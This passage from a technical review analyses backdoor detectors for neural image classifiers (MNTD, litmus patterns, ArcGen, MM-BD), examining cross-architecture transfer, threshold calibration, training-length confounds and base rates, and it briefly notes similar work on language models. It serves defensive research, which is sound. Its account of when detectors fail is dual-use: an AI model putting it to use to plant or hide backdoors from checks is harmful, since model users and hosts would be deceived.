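Each figure is rough because it is based on so few models. A standard approximation gives a standard error of about 8 points at an AUC of 81% and about 6 points at 90%, so the true value for ResNet-18 could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 96%. Chance could easily produce the gap between the best and worst architectures. Each figure equals a whole number of correctly ordered pairs out of 256 (208 for ResNet-18), which suggests that it comes from a single run. The average over all six architectures, 85.2%, is more reliable.

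Xu and colleagues give the total number of shadow models as 640, but 320 seems more likely. They describe 32 clean and 32 backdoored models for each of the five training architectures, and later repeat the figure of 64 per architecture. They report no AUC for cat-and-dog models of a seen architecture, so the test doesn't show how much worse MNTD performs on unseen architectures.

Huang and colleagues ran a similar test of the one-pixel signature on digit classifiers. They trained the detector on two of three architectures and tested it on the third.

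| Trained on | Tested on | Models classified correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 and VGG-10 | LeNet-5 | 85.20 ± 5.85 |
| LeNet-5 and VGG-10 | ResNet-8 | 76.50 ± 12.07 |
| LeNet-5 and ResNet-8 | VGG-10 | 80.00 ± 3.57 |

LeNet-5 is the only one of the three architectures with a published accuracy on digits for a detector trained and tested on the same architecture, 95.72%. Compared with that result, holding LeNet-5 out of training raised the error rate from about 4% to about 15%. Huang and colleagues do not define the ± figures. If they are standard deviations over repeated runs, a detector's accuracy on ResNet-8 could easily be 65% in one run and 88% in the next.

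To test litmus patterns on other architectures, Kolouri and colleagues trained 600 traffic-sign networks resembling VGG and 400 resembling ResNet-18, half of them backdoored, randomly varying their depth and number of filters. Patterns optimised on a single fixed architecture still separated clean from backdoored models, and patterns optimised on a VGG design also worked on ResNets and vice versa, "albeit with some sensitivity loss". They show these results only as curves, and they advise optimising the patterns on the same type of architecture as the target. They do not report a run without dropout, so it is unclear how much dropout helped the patterns transfer.

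### Same measurements, different values

Huang and colleagues call the one-pixel signature "architecture-agnostic", which is true of how a defender computes it. Networks with the same image size and classes yield signatures of the same size, whatever their layers look like, and the same is true of the rows that MNTD and litmus patterns use. But a meta-classifier works across architectures only if the numbers also mean the same thing in each one, and being able to compute them does not guarantee that.

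Suppose a detector uses one number per model. In architecture A, the number is about 0.2 for clean models and 0.4 for backdoored ones, so the detector learns to flag values above 0.3. In architecture B, clean models score near 0.5 and backdoored ones near 0.7. The detector flags every model of architecture B, so if half of them are clean, half of its verdicts are wrong. Its AUC on B is still 100%, because every backdoored model scores higher than every clean one. The AUC falls only if the order changes, for example if backdoored models of a third architecture score lower than clean ones.

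Huang and colleagues report accuracy, which depends on the threshold, so some of the one-pixel signature's drop in accuracy could come from a shift of this kind. A new threshold would correct that part of the drop, but setting one requires some example models of the new architecture.

### A harder test in 2025

Yang and colleagues tested transfer between architectures on classifiers of German traffic signs (GTSRB, 43 classes) with ordinary patch backdoors. They first trained MNTD and litmus patterns on one small convolutional architecture, the "simple CNN", and then added a second, SENet18. The table gives the AUC in per cent, with the architectures seen in training in bold.

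| Detector and training architectures | Simple CNN | SENet18 | ResNet18 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNTD, simple CNN | **97.6** | 54.4 | 55.3 | 46.6 |
| MNTD, simple CNN and SENet18 | **96.7** | **86.2** | 74.0 | 52.9 |
| Litmus patterns, simple CNN | **94.5** | 46.3 | 56.3 | 53.3 |
| Litmus patterns, simple CNN and SENet18 | **92.0** | **70.1** | 59.0 | 53.6 |

When trained on one architecture, both detectors performed close to chance on the other three. Adding SENet18 to the training set improved MNTD considerably on ResNet18, which has a similar design, but hardly at all on MobileNetV2.

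Backdoors might be harder to detect in some architectures, whether or not the detector was trained on those architectures. Yang and colleagues also repeated the traffic-sign test with eight sets of training architectures, which makes it possible to check this. Four architectures were in some of these sets but not others. The next table averages the published AUCs for each of these four.

| Target architecture | MNTD, seen | MNTD, unseen | Litmus patterns, seen | Litmus patterns, unseen |
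|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple CNN | 97.8 | 53.9 | 93.4 | 52.6 |
| SENet18 | 87.9 | 69.6 | 72.2 | 54.4 |
| ResNet18 | 92.5 | 75.7 | 72.1 | 61.2 |
| MobileNetV2 | 84.6 | 55.7 | 67.4 | 54.1 |

MNTD scores 17 to 44 points lower on an architecture when its training set leaves that architecture out. The simple CNN is the easiest of the four architectures when the detector is trained on it but the hardest for MNTD when it is not, so the drop can't be due only to some architectures being harder than others.

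### Why the scores fall

Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to differences between the outputs of different architectures. They plotted the models' outputs on the tuned queries using t-SNE, which displays high-dimensional data so that similar items are close together. The models clustered by architecture, and those with unseen architectures were apart from the ones used to train the meta-classifier. Yang and colleagues also point out that the accuracy of clean networks on traffic signs varies by architecture, from 92.3% to 97.0%. This is weaker evidence, because accuracy on real signs doesn't determine how a network responds to artificial queries.

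The clusters cannot be the whole explanation, at least for litmus patterns. The original version of this method classifies a model using a weighted sum of its logits. If a new architecture added the same amounts to the logits of all its models, clean and backdoored, every weighted sum would shift equally. The order of the models would stay the same, so the AUC would not change. A fall to about 50% means that the backdoor itself affects the outputs differently in the new architecture.

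The detector's ranking sometimes seems to reverse on an unfamiliar architecture. Litmus patterns often scored far below 50%, and as low as 28.8%, on EfficientNetB0, which was never in the training sets. The detector rated most backdoored models of this design as cleaner than most clean ones. The outputs still contained information about the backdoor, but the relationship the detector had learned was reversed for these models.

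### ArcGen: hiding the architecture from the detector

ArcGen, the detector that Yang and colleagues propose, still queries the target model and classifies its outputs, but it first tries to remove whatever in those outputs reveals the architecture. The defender trains shadow models of several architectures, using randomly drawn triggers as in MNTD, but inserts each backdoor (the same trigger and target label) into one model of every architecture. Training then combines the following parts.

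1. **Alignment layers.** The defender sends the queries q to a shadow model m and gets the class probabilities p = m(q). Two fully connected layers convert p into a list of features e of the same length. Both the queries and these layers are adjustable.
2. **Detection loss.** A small network reads e and returns a score for "backdoored". The loss L_t is the average error of this score over all the shadow models, much as in MNTD.
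3. **Architecture discriminator.** A second network tries to guess from e which architecture the model has. If d(e) is the probability it assigns to the correct architecture, its loss L_ad is the average of −ln d(e).
4. **Distribution-level alignment.** The discriminator adjusts its weights to reduce L_ad, while the queries and alignment layers change so as to increase it. Their own alignment loss is therefore L_dla = −L_ad, and they minimise L_t + λ · L_dla, with λ = 1 in the experiments.
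5. **Sample-level alignment.** Every five passes over the shadow models, an extra update pulls together the features of models that have the same backdoor but different architectures.
6. **Architecture randomisation.** During training, the defender sets randomly chosen weights of the shadow models to zero, which imitates small changes in their design.

The fourth step uses gradient reversal. A layer between the features and the discriminator passes the features on unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient on the way back. A single backward pass can then train the discriminator to recognise architectures and the alignment layers to make them harder to tell apart. With three architectures, the discriminator's loss is near 0 when its predictions are confident and correct, and ln 3 (about 1.10) when it gives each architecture equal probability. Ideally, training ends with a loss near ln 3,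 while L_t keeps the alignment layers from also erasing the signs of the backdoor.

The loss in the fifth step is

L_sla = Σ over backdoors of [1 / (n(n − 1))] · Σ over k ≠ l of (1 − cos(e_k, e_l))

where n is the number of models that share a backdoor and cos(e_k, e_l) is the cosine of the angle between two models' features. The features (1, 2) and (2, 4) point in the same direction, so their distance is 0. The features (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, and their distance is 1. Minimising this loss encourages the same backdoor to leave the same trace in every design, which addresses the problem that a mere shift of clusters would not explain.

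Yang and colleagues justify the alignment layers by the universal approximation theorem, according to which a large enough network can approximate a very wide range of functions. The theorem shows only that suitable layers exist. The training involves no unseen architecture, so experiments are needed to test whether layers that hide the differences between three designs also work on a fourth.

### How much ArcGen helps

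In the main comparison, Yang and colleagues trained all three detectors on the simple CNN, SENet18 and ResNet18, with 256 clean and 256 backdoored shadow models per architecture. They tested the detectors on those architectures and on three not used in training, MobileNetV2, ShuffleNetV2 and EfficientNetB0. The table gives the average AUC, in per cent, for each group of three.

| Target models | MNTD, seen / unseen | Litmus patterns, seen / unseen | ArcGen, seen / unseen |
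|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, patch | 90.7 / 53.4 | 74.5 / 48.9 | 97.7 / 80.1 |
| Traffic signs, blend | 91.3 / 59.8 | 71.6 / 46.5 | 98.7 / 80.1 |
| Digits, patch | 83.8 / 66.8 | 85.8 / 68.7 | 87.6 / 81.1 |
| Digits, blend | 94.7 / 77.9 | 82.3 / 65.1 | 95.2 / 89.1 |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 69.3 / 55.9 | 63.3 / 51.3 | 92.9 / 82.5 |
| CIFAR-10, blend | 73.7 / 52.9 | 66.8 / 49.7 | 96.4 / 89.3 |

ArcGen had the highest AUC on every unseen architecture in this comparison. The improvement of "up to 42.5%" reported in the abstract is in percentage points. It is the difference between ArcGen's AUC of 97.05% and MNTD's 54.55% on MobileNetV2 traffic-sign models with blended triggers, a relative improvement of 78%.

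ArcGen still loses between 6 and 19 points on unseen architectures, and its results vary. On traffic-sign models that use EfficientNetB0, it scored only 61.8% against patches and 57.0% against blends. Yang and colleagues call this an isolated case and say that ArcGen did about as well on EfficientNetB0 as on seen architectures for the other datasets. That overstates ArcGen's performance on CIFAR-10 with patches, where it scored 74.5% on EfficientNetB0 but at least 92% on each seen architecture.

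MNTD's scores on CIFAR-10 are low even for seen architectures. Yang and colleagues measured an average of 69.3%, compared with the 91.95% that Xu and colleagues had reported for patches. Yang and colleagues used more accurate networks and spread 1,536 shadow models over three architectures, whereas Xu and colleagues used 4,096 of a single architecture. The *Model X-ray* team measured similarly low scores, so an unfamiliar architecture is only one of the reasons MNTD fails on this dataset.

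Yang and colleagues also report one AUC for all six architectures together. For CIFAR-10 models with patches, ArcGen's combined AUC is 79.9%, while its six separate AUCs average 87.7%. The combined figure is probably lower because it also compares backdoored models of one architecture with clean models of another, and because typical scores still differ between architectures. If so, no single threshold would suit all six architectures, even with ArcGen.

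### ImageNet and vision transformers

Yang and colleagues then moved to ten classes of ImageNet. They trained the detectors on three convolutional architectures, MobileNetV2, ResNet18 and EfficientNetB0, with 64 clean and 64 backdoored models of each. The unseen architectures included three vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate the patches to one another instead of sliding filters over the image, as convolutional networks do. Vision transformers differ from convolutional networks much more than convolutional networks differ from one another.

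Against patch triggers, ArcGen scored 81.0%, 79.6% and 88.1% on the three transformers, and 88.4% and 93.9% on the two unseen convolutional networks. The test used 64 backdoored models per architecture, so each figure has a standard error of roughly three to four points. The transformers started from pretrained weights, so the result might not hold for transformers an attacker trained from scratch.

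In another test, the shadow models classified ten ImageNet classes and the target models classified ten different ones. The third output could therefore represent a breed of dog in the shadow models and a vehicle in the target models. ArcGen's average over the eight architectures fell from 87.9% to 82.2% for patches. MNTD averaged 72.1% in this test, and 81.8% on the three seen architectures. Both detectors take the outputs in a fixed order, so it is surprising that they still worked as well as they did. They must be using something that doesn't depend on which class each output represents, perhaps how concentrated the probabilities are.

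### Unfamiliar attacks on unfamiliar architectures

Yang and colleagues also tested the detectors on three attacks they had not been trained on. They used the sinusoidal attack (SIG) on digit models. On traffic-sign models, they used WaNet, which warps the image, and BppAttack, which reduces its colour depth.

MNTD handled these new triggers better than it handled new architectures. On SENet18 and ResNet18, which it had seen in training, it scored 97.6% and 93.3% against SIG, and at least 98% on both against WaNet and BppAttack. On unseen architectures, its score against SIG fell to 69.3% on MobileNetV2, 81.7% on ShuffleNetV2 and 82.0% on EfficientNetB0, while ArcGen scored between 88.0% and 90.2%. ArcGen also beat both older detectors on every unseen architecture against WaNet and BppAttack.

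The near-perfect scores call for some caution. WaNet and BppAttack are meant to be stealthy, yet MNTD did better against them than against ordinary patches in traffic-sign models of the same two architectures, where it scored below 89%. WaNet trains the network on extra "noise" images and BppAttack uses contrastive and adversarial training, while the clean models in the comparison had ordinary training. A detector could therefore separate the two groups by detecting the unusual training rather than the backdoor. Testing clean models with the same extra training would show whether this happened, but Yang and colleagues do not mention any such models.

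### Which parts of ArcGen matter

Yang and colleagues removed the parts of the traffic-sign detector one at a time to see what each contributed. The figures are AUCs, in per cent, for all six architectures together.

| Version | Patch | Blend |
|---|---|---|
| Full ArcGen | 87.0 | 90.0 |
| Without sample-level alignment | 86.0 | 88.7 |
| Without distribution-level alignment | 83.8 | 85.6 |
| Without either alignment loss | 73.6 | 73.6 |
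| Without random masking of weights | 84.2 | 88.3 |
| Without separate alignment layers | 53.8 | 56.9 |
| MNTD, for comparison | 74.6 | 75.7 |

Removing both alignment losses brings ArcGen down to about MNTD's level, even though the additional layers remain. The improvement therefore comes from training the features to ignore the architecture, not from a larger network. Either loss alone produces most of the improvement. This ablation is the best evidence for Yang and colleagues' diagnosis because it shows what happens when the suspected cause is changed, which a plot of clusters can't do.

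The last version of ArcGen is harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues moved the alignment layers into the detector rather than deleting them, so the discriminator received the raw outputs. The AUC fell to between 51% and 62% even on seen architectures, where MNTD, which has no such layers, scored between 87% and 97%. In this version, the only way to hide the architecture is to change the queries, which apparently ruins them for finding backdoors. The result shows that gradient reversal needs the alignment layers, but not that detectors in general need them.

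### The choice of training architectures

Across the eight training sets, the choice of architectures seems to matter more than the number. None of the sets included ShuffleNetV2 or EfficientNetB0, so these two allow a fair comparison. The table gives the average AUC on them, in per cent, for traffic-sign models with patches.

| Training architectures | MNTD | Litmus patterns | ArcGen |
|---|---|---|---|
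| Simple CNN, SENet18 | 46.8 | 42.1 | 57.0 |
| Simple CNN, MobileNetV2 | 61.1 | 59.1 | 86.7 |
| ResNet18, MobileNetV2 | 67.8 | 78.8 | 88.4 |
| Simple CNN, SENet18, ResNet18 | 51.7 | 45.8 | 72.9 |
| Simple CNN, MobileNetV2, ResNet18 | 67.3 | 57.5 | 82.9 |
| Simple CNN, SENet18, MobileNetV2 | 65.9 | 51.6 | 82.3 |
| MobileNetV2, SENet18, ResNet18 | 74.8 | 66.9 | 92.9 |
| All four | 65.6 | 55.9 | 82.4 |

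Yang and colleagues note that adding architectures to the training set does not always help, and they leave the reason to future work. In their figures, all three detectors did worst with the two training sets that lacked MobileNetV2. This makes sense because MobileNetV2, ShuffleNetV2 and EfficientNetB0 all rely on depthwise convolutions, which reduce computation by filtering each channel separately. Including one of these networks in the training set therefore exposes the detector to some of what the others have in common with it.

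Training on the simple CNN, however, seems to make the detectors worse. All three did best with the two training sets that left it out, and adding it to MobileNetV2, SENet18 and ResNet18 lowered every detector's average by at least 9 points. One possible reason is that backdoors are easiest to detect in the simple CNN, so training favours queries that suit it and neglects signs of backdoors that the more modern networks share. A defender would do better to train on a few architectures similar to the likely targets than to add any design that is quick to train.

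The main comparison used the simple CNN, SENet18 and ResNet18 as training architectures, one of the two sets without MobileNetV2. Yang and colleagues say they picked these architectures at random. With the best of the eight sets, ArcGen scored 95.6% on ShuffleNetV2 and 90.2% on EfficientNetB0, while MNTD scored 81.6% and 68.0%. Both the older detectors' failure and ArcGen's limits look less severe with better training architectures.

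### What ArcGen asks of the defender

ArcGen's defender holds 45% of the training data and the attacker 55%. In Xu and colleagues' main tests of MNTD, the defender had 2%. Yang and colleagues argue that models trained on little data behave unpredictably and make a poor basis for the features. With this much data, their clean traffic-sign shadow models were slightly more accurate than the clean target models (95.5% against 95.2%). Like litmus patterns, ArcGen is therefore better suited to a site that checks many models than to a single customer. It has not been tested with the small dataset that MNTD was designed for.

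Training the 1,536 shadow models for one dataset took 48 hours on eight graphics cards, with each model taking 15 minutes on average. Training ArcGen took another three and a half hours, compared with about half an hour for MNTD. Yang and colleagues point out that a defender does this training only once, whereas MNTD needs new shadow models for every new architecture. But ArcGen, like MNTD, works only for a fixed number of classes.

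### A detector with no training architectures

Another way to avoid the problem is to use no shadow models. *MM-BD* (2022) describes a detector that looks for one anomaly, whatever the trigger looks like. For each class c, the defender searches for the input that gives that class the largest lead over all the others:

M_c = max over x of [f_c(x) − max over k ≠ c of f_k(x)]

Here f_c(x) is the logit of class c for input x. A trigger has to override everything else in an image, so a backdoor may make the maximum margin M_c of its target class unusually high. If nine classes have margins between 10 and 14 and the tenth has a margin of 40, the tenth is probably the target of a backdoor. The search can start from arbitrary inputs, so it needs no clean images. Like Neural Cleanse, it flags a class that differs from the rest, so an all-to-all attack should be harder to detect.

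Yang and colleagues tested MM-BD against patch triggers. Across the six architectures, it averaged 75.8% on traffic signs, 71.8% on digits and 70.2% on CIFAR-10. MNTD averaged 72.1%, 75.3% and 62.6% on the same datasets, so MM-BD, which requires no training, did about as well overall as MNTD, which had needed 1,536 shadow models. ArcGen beat MM-BD by 12.5 to 17.9 points on average, depending on the dataset.

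MM-BD's scores also depend heavily on the architecture. On CIFAR-10, it scored about 94% on SENet18 and ResNet18 but 58.2% on MobileNetV2 and 44.9% on EfficientNetB0. On the three vision transformers, it scored between 46.9% and 53.1%, no better than guessing. MM-BD isn't trained on any architecture, so its low scores must mean that the anomaly it looks for is weaker or missing in some designs. On traffic signs, EfficientNetB0 was also the worst of the six architectures for MNTD, litmus patterns and ArcGen, so its design may be part of the difficulty.

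The MM-BD scores may be cruder than the others. On the three smaller datasets, they are multiples of 1/512 (for example, 0.5996 is 307/512). This would happen if Yang and colleagues had counted yes-or-no verdicts on 512 models instead of ranking the models by how abnormal their margins were. Verdicts depend on a threshold, so MM-BD might rank models better than these scores suggest.

Later detectors have also tried to avoid training on particular architectures. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* uses random vectors to probe only the final part of the network, which most classifiers have in a similar form, and needs no data. *Lie Detector* (2025) has the defender obtain models for the same task from two independent providers and compare them using kernel alignment. This measures how similarly the two networks group the same inputs, so it works even if their layers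 have different sizes. Unlike MNTD, both methods need access to a network's internal values.

### Why the 2021 and 2025 results differ

MNTD averaged 85.2% on unseen architectures in Xu and colleagues' tests, far above the 53% to 78% it averaged in Yang and colleagues' main comparison. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because the standard error of the 85.2% average, taken over six architectures, is only about three points.

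The variety of training architectures is the most plausible reason. Xu and colleagues always trained on five modern designs, while Yang and colleagues trained on between one and four architectures, usually including the simple CNN. In Yang and colleagues' results, a better choice of three architectures raised MNTD's average on ShuffleNetV2 and EfficientNetB0 from 51.7% to 74.8%, and five modern designs might well raise it further. The number of shadow models is unlikely to be the reason, since Yang and colleagues used more of them (1,536 in the main comparison) than Xu and colleagues, who probably used 320.

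Given the size of the errors, Xu and colleagues' results show no sign that the detector does better on a new architecture when it has trained on a close relative. When they held out ResNet-18, the detector still trained on ResNet-50, and the two DenseNets formed a similar pair. The detector averaged 84.3% on these four architectures and 86.9% on MobileNet v2 and GoogLeNet, which had no close relative in the training set.

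The number of classes may also affect how well a detector generalises. Ten queries produce 20 numbers from a cat-and-dog model but 430 from a traffic-sign model, which has 43 classes. With fewer numbers, a meta-classifier has less opportunity to learn details peculiar to one architecture. But MNTD did no better on unseen CIFAR-10 models, which have ten classes, than on unseen traffic-sign models, so having few classes is not enough to make a detector work on new architectures.

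The effects of other differences are harder to separate. Xu and colleagues drew the backdoors in the target and shadow models from the same random distribution, so the detector was tested on the same kinds of trigger it had trained on. Qiu and colleagues later tested MNTD on VGG11 networks, but they changed the training as well as the architecture, so their test can't isolate the effect of either. Repeating the cat-and-dog test with one to five training architectures, and with enough target models to bring the standard error down to two or three points, would show how much of the difference is due to the variety of training architectures.

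## What does a detector's score say about a single model?

Most of the results so far are AUCs, which measure how well a detector ranks backdoored models above clean ones. Someone who has downloaded one network has a single score, say 7.3, and needs a threshold to decide whether it is high enough to reject the network. The MNTD paper doesn't give a threshold, and the released code uses the median score of the models under test. With only one model, the median is that model's own score, so it can't be used to judge the model.

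In 2022, Qiu and colleagues used the released code to test whether MNTD can judge individual models. An IEEE journal later published their evaluation as *Toward a Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*.

### A threshold taken from the shadow models

A user with only one target model still has the scores of many shadow models, so Qiu and colleagues used the median of those scores as the threshold. This is sensible because half of the shadow models are backdoored, so if the meta-classifier separates the two groups, the median falls between them. The code trains five meta-classifiers per dataset, and each was tested on 256 clean and 256 backdoored target models. The table gives the results for patch triggers.

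| Dataset and meta-classifier | Threshold from the shadow models | Median score of the target models | Correct verdicts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1 | −4.69 | 15.70 | 50.00 |
| Digits, 2 | −0.80 | 6.93 | 50.20 |
| Digits, 3 | −0.36 | 8.33 | 50.00 |
| Digits, 4 | −3.46 | 5.60 | 50.00 |
| Digits, 5 | −4.39 | 1.60 | 50.00 |
| CIFAR-10, 1 | −2.64 | 2.98 | 50.00 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 | −0.24 | 3.14 | 50.00 |
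| CIFAR-10, 3 | 0.03 | 8.09 | 52.34 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 | −2.90 | 8.57 | 50.00 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 | −3.26 | 7.64 | 50.00 |

The MNTD detector in the first row flags practically every digit model as backdoored, although it ranks them almost perfectly. Its threshold is −4.69, while half of the target models score above 15.70. It was right about exactly 256 of the 512 models. Because the ranking is so good, nearly all models below the threshold would be clean, and each would add a correct verdict to the 256 for the backdoored ones. A total of exactly 256 therefore means that practically no model scored below −4.69. The best of the ten, the third meta-classifier for CIFAR-10, correctly identified only about a dozen of the 256 clean models. The results for blended triggers were just as poor, with between 49.8% and 52.5% correct.

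The same score also means different things in different meta-classifiers for the same task. For a digit model, a score of 7 is well below the middle of the first meta-classifier's range and well above the middle of the fifth's. Another possible threshold is 0, which corresponds to an estimated 50% probability of a backdoor under the training loss, but Qiu and colleagues do not report how well it works. One-class MNTD has a built-in cut-off, but the defender also fits that cut-off to shadow models, so it could fail in the same way.

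Qiu and colleagues conclude that it is unclear how to use MNTD on an individual model. Their experiment supports only the narrower claim that a threshold set on the shadow models does not carry over to the target models. They suspect this is because the two groups were trained differently, the shadow models with many passes through a small dataset and the target models with only a few through a larger one.

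Detectors with a fixed threshold can also fail on single models. Qiu and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse, with its usual threshold of 2, on four large architectures with 19 to 152 layers. For each architecture, they used one clean and one backdoored model on both CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. Neural Cleanse classified both models correctly in only one of the eight pairs. It flagged both models in two pairs and missed the backdoored model in the other five. ABS, which looks for suspicious neurons, flags a model if a reconstructed trigger works on more than 88% of images. It missed backdoors with success rates above 99% when the attacker had poisoned 11% of the data or less. One model per case is little evidence. Qiu and colleagues still rate Neural Cleanse as the most robust of the three methods and MNTD as the least.

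### Longer training raises the score

A better threshold would not fix errors in how the scores rank the models, so Qiu and colleagues also tested the ranking. They kept the meta-classifier fixed and changed how they trained the target models. In each test they changed either the number of epochs (passes through the data), the batch size (the number of images per weight update) or the share of the training data used, and they did so in only one group of models.

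The next table shows the effects on CIFAR-10 models. The numbers of weight updates are calculated from the settings and exclude the triggered copies in the poisoned data.

| Change | Updates, clean models | Updates, backdoored models | Effect on AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 | About 96% for patches |
| Clean models: 8 epochs instead of 4 | 2,000 | 1,000 | Fell to about 50% for patches |
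| Backdoored models: 1 epoch instead of 4 | 1,000 | 250 | Fell to about 65% for blends |
| Clean models: batches of 32 instead of 100 | About 3,100 | 1,000 | Fell |
| Backdoored models: batches of 400 instead of 100 | 1,000 | 250 | Fell |
| Clean models: more of the training data | More than 1,000 | 1,000 | Fell |
| Backdoored models: less of the training data | 1,000 | Fewer than 1,000 | Fell |

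In every row, the AUC fell when the clean models had more training or the backdoored models had less. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to convergence, the point where further training changes a network little. The closer a model is to convergence, the higher MNTD scores it, whether or not it has a backdoor.

These tests change the training of only one group, so they don't estimate how MNTD would perform on a typical mixture of models. An AUC is an average over pairs of one clean and one backdoored model, so if half of the clean models had trained for four epochs and half for eight, the AUC against the same backdoored models would be about 73%, halfway between 96% and 50%. That average doesn't help someone with a single model, who cannot tell whether a high score comes from a backdoor or a few extra epochs.

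Longer training is also the more realistic case, because few people would publish or download a CIFAR-10 network that is only 61% accurate.

### When clean models score higher

Qiu and colleagues then ran two tests that were closer to practice. They trained 20 clean and 20 backdoored networks on the full CIFAR-10 training set, using VGG11, an architecture that none of the shadow models had. They trained the backdoored networks for 50 epochs in both tests, and the clean ones for 50 epochs in one test and 100 in the other.

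| Epochs, clean / backdoored | Clean accuracy, clean / backdoored (%) | Median score, clean / backdoored | AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 80.02 / 79.84 | 46.83 / 45.18 | 43.20 |
| 100 / 50 | 80.65 / 79.84 | 82.86 / 45.18 | 13.30 |

With 20 models in each group, the AUC of a detector that guessed at random would have a standard error of about nine percentage points, so the AUC of 43.20% is consistent with guessing. The AUC of 13.30% means that the clean model scored higher in almost 87% of pairs. It is about four standard errors below 50%, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

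As with litmus patterns on EfficientNetB0, an AUC far below 50% means the score distinguishes the groups, but in the opposite direction to the one the detector learned. Here, the obvious difference is that one group trained for twice as long. Reversing the score would raise the AUC to 86.70% on these 40 models, but the reversed detector would fail wherever the original works, so a user would have to know in advance which case applied to their model.

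The first VGG11 test changed too many things at once to show why the ranking failed. The second test differs from it only in how long the clean models were trained. Training them for another 50 epochs raised their median score from 46.83 to 82.86 but their accuracy by only 0.63 points. The score therefore depends on something that keeps changing after accuracy has almost stopped improving.

### What the meta-classifier may have learned

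The logits may continue to change in size, though this is an inference that Qiu and colleagues did not test. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, further training can still reduce its loss by making its logits larger. Suppose its logits for two classes are 1 and 3, and a detector's score is twice the second minus the first, which is 5. After more training, the logits are 2 and 6. The network still predicts the second class, so its accuracy is the same, but the score is now 10. With a threshold of 7, the detector would label this clean network "clean" before the extra training and "backdoored" after it.

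MNTD's meta-classifier could have learned to associate a backdoor with longer training, because the backdoored shadow models train on added triggered copies of images. These copies give a backdoored model 5% to 50% more images per epoch. If clean and backdoored models train for the same number of epochs, a clean CIFAR-10 model gets 1,000 updates and a backdoored one gets 1,050 to 1,500. The target models in the basic tests differ in the same way, so a meta-classifier that partly measured the amount of training would have scored well on them.

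The number of updates can't fully explain the score, though. If it did, doubling the clean models' training would have put all of them above the backdoored ones, and the AUC would have fallen to about 0 instead of 50%. The backdoored models trained for one epoch had at most 375 updates, compared with 1,000 for the clean ones, yet they scored higher in about 65% of pairs. MNTD apparently also detects some effect of poisoned training, but the effect is small enough for ordinary differences in training to hide it.

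Qiu and colleagues suggest that the effect comes from how easily a network learns a backdoor. Their measurements of the shadow models fit this. On CIFAR-10, the backdoored shadow models classified only 38.4% of clean images correctly, but they gave the attacker's label to 82.1% of triggered ones. On digits, the figures were 94.2% and 86.1%. So even a poorly trained network learns its backdoor fairly thoroughly. If the meta-classifier learned to detect thorough learning of any kind, it would also give high scores to clean networks that had learned their main task well.

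Accuracy on clean inputs is another possible cue, but a weak one, because the backdoored shadow models were only about one percentage point less accurate than the clean models on both datasets.

Some shadow models labelled "backdoored" may have backdoors that hardly work. The shadow models' average success rates of 82% and 86% are low compared with the target models, where patch backdoors worked on more than 99% of triggered images. About a fifth of the backdoored shadow models have blended triggers, which are faint and may be hard to learn from 1,000 images. If every blended trigger had failed and every patch had worked perfectly, the average would have been 80%. A model trained on poisoned data is labelled "backdoored" even if its backdoor doesn't work, so it would teach the meta-classifier to recognise poisoned training instead of backdoors. The averages alone don't show whether this happened.

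A simple experiment could measure how much the extra training contributes to the AUC. The defender would train each clean model on extra copies of ordinary images, so that it had as many updates as a backdoored one, and then measure the AUC again. Qiu and colleagues do not report this test.

### How many flagged models are really backdoored?

Even a detector with a well-chosen threshold can be wrong about most of the models it flags, if backdoors are rare. Let b be the share of models that are backdoored, d the share of those that the detector flags, and f the share of clean models that it flags by mistake. The share of flagged models that really are backdoored is then

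b · d / (b · d + (1 − b) · f)

Suppose one model in 100 is backdoored, and the detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. Of 1,000 models, 10 are backdoored and 990 are clean. The detector flags 9 of the 10 and 99 of the 990, so 9 of the 108 flagged models, or about 8%, are backdoored.

A detector that catches 90% of backdoored models at a false-alarm rate of 10% is roughly comparable to MNTD in its original tests. If the scores of clean and backdoored models follow normal distributions with the same spread, those rates correspond to an AUC of about 96.5%. MNTD's AUC averaged 97.1% in the original basic tests and 91.95% for patch triggers on CIFAR-10.

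Nobody knows how common backdoored models are, so the figure of one in 100 is only an illustration. But Xu and colleagues say that most models from providers are clean, and they give this as a reason not to try to remove backdoors from every model. Half the models in their test sets are backdoored, as in nearly all the test sets in this literature. In such a set, 90% of the models flagged by the same detector would be backdoored.

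A pass is more informative than a flag in this example. The detector clears 892 models, only one of which is backdoored, so using a cleared model lowers the risk from 1% to about 0.1%. A user with several similar models to choose from could reject any that the detector flags. The same policy would work badly for a site that hosts models, because it would turn away 99 honest providers for every nine dishonest ones.

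Such a site could run a second, slower test on the flagged models. If the second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first's, about 45% of the models that both tests flagged would be backdoored. The mistakes are probably not independent, however, because some architectures are hard for several detectors at once.

### Possible remedies

**Calibrating on clean models.** A defender could set the threshold using the scores of clean reference models trained in the same way as the target model, instead of the shadow models' median. If the target is also clean and its training was the same, it has a one in 100 chance of scoring higher than all of 99 reference models, so flagging it only in that case keeps the false-alarm rate at 1%. With 19 reference models, the rate would be 5%.

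This would probably correct the threshold for digit models, which MNTD ranks almost perfectly. It would not help with the VGG11 networks, because the backdoored ones score no higher than the clean ones. A threshold based on clean VGG11 models would produce the intended number of false alarms, but few backdoored models would exceed it.

Calibration also requires knowledge and data that the user may lack. A network's files may not show how long it was trained or on what data, and a user who could train 99 equally good networks would not need to download one. The approach is more practical for a site that already holds many trusted models for the same task. Qiu and colleagues tested only the shadow models' median, so it is unclear how well calibration would work.

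When training the shadow models, a defender could randomise the number of epochs, the batch size and the amount of data as well as the trigger, drawing them independently of whether the model gets a backdoor. Training length would then no longer help the meta-classifier predict which models have backdoors, so it would have to rely on other signs. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) found a similar sensitivity to training in a detector that reads language models' weights. They suggested varying the training of its example models but did not test this.

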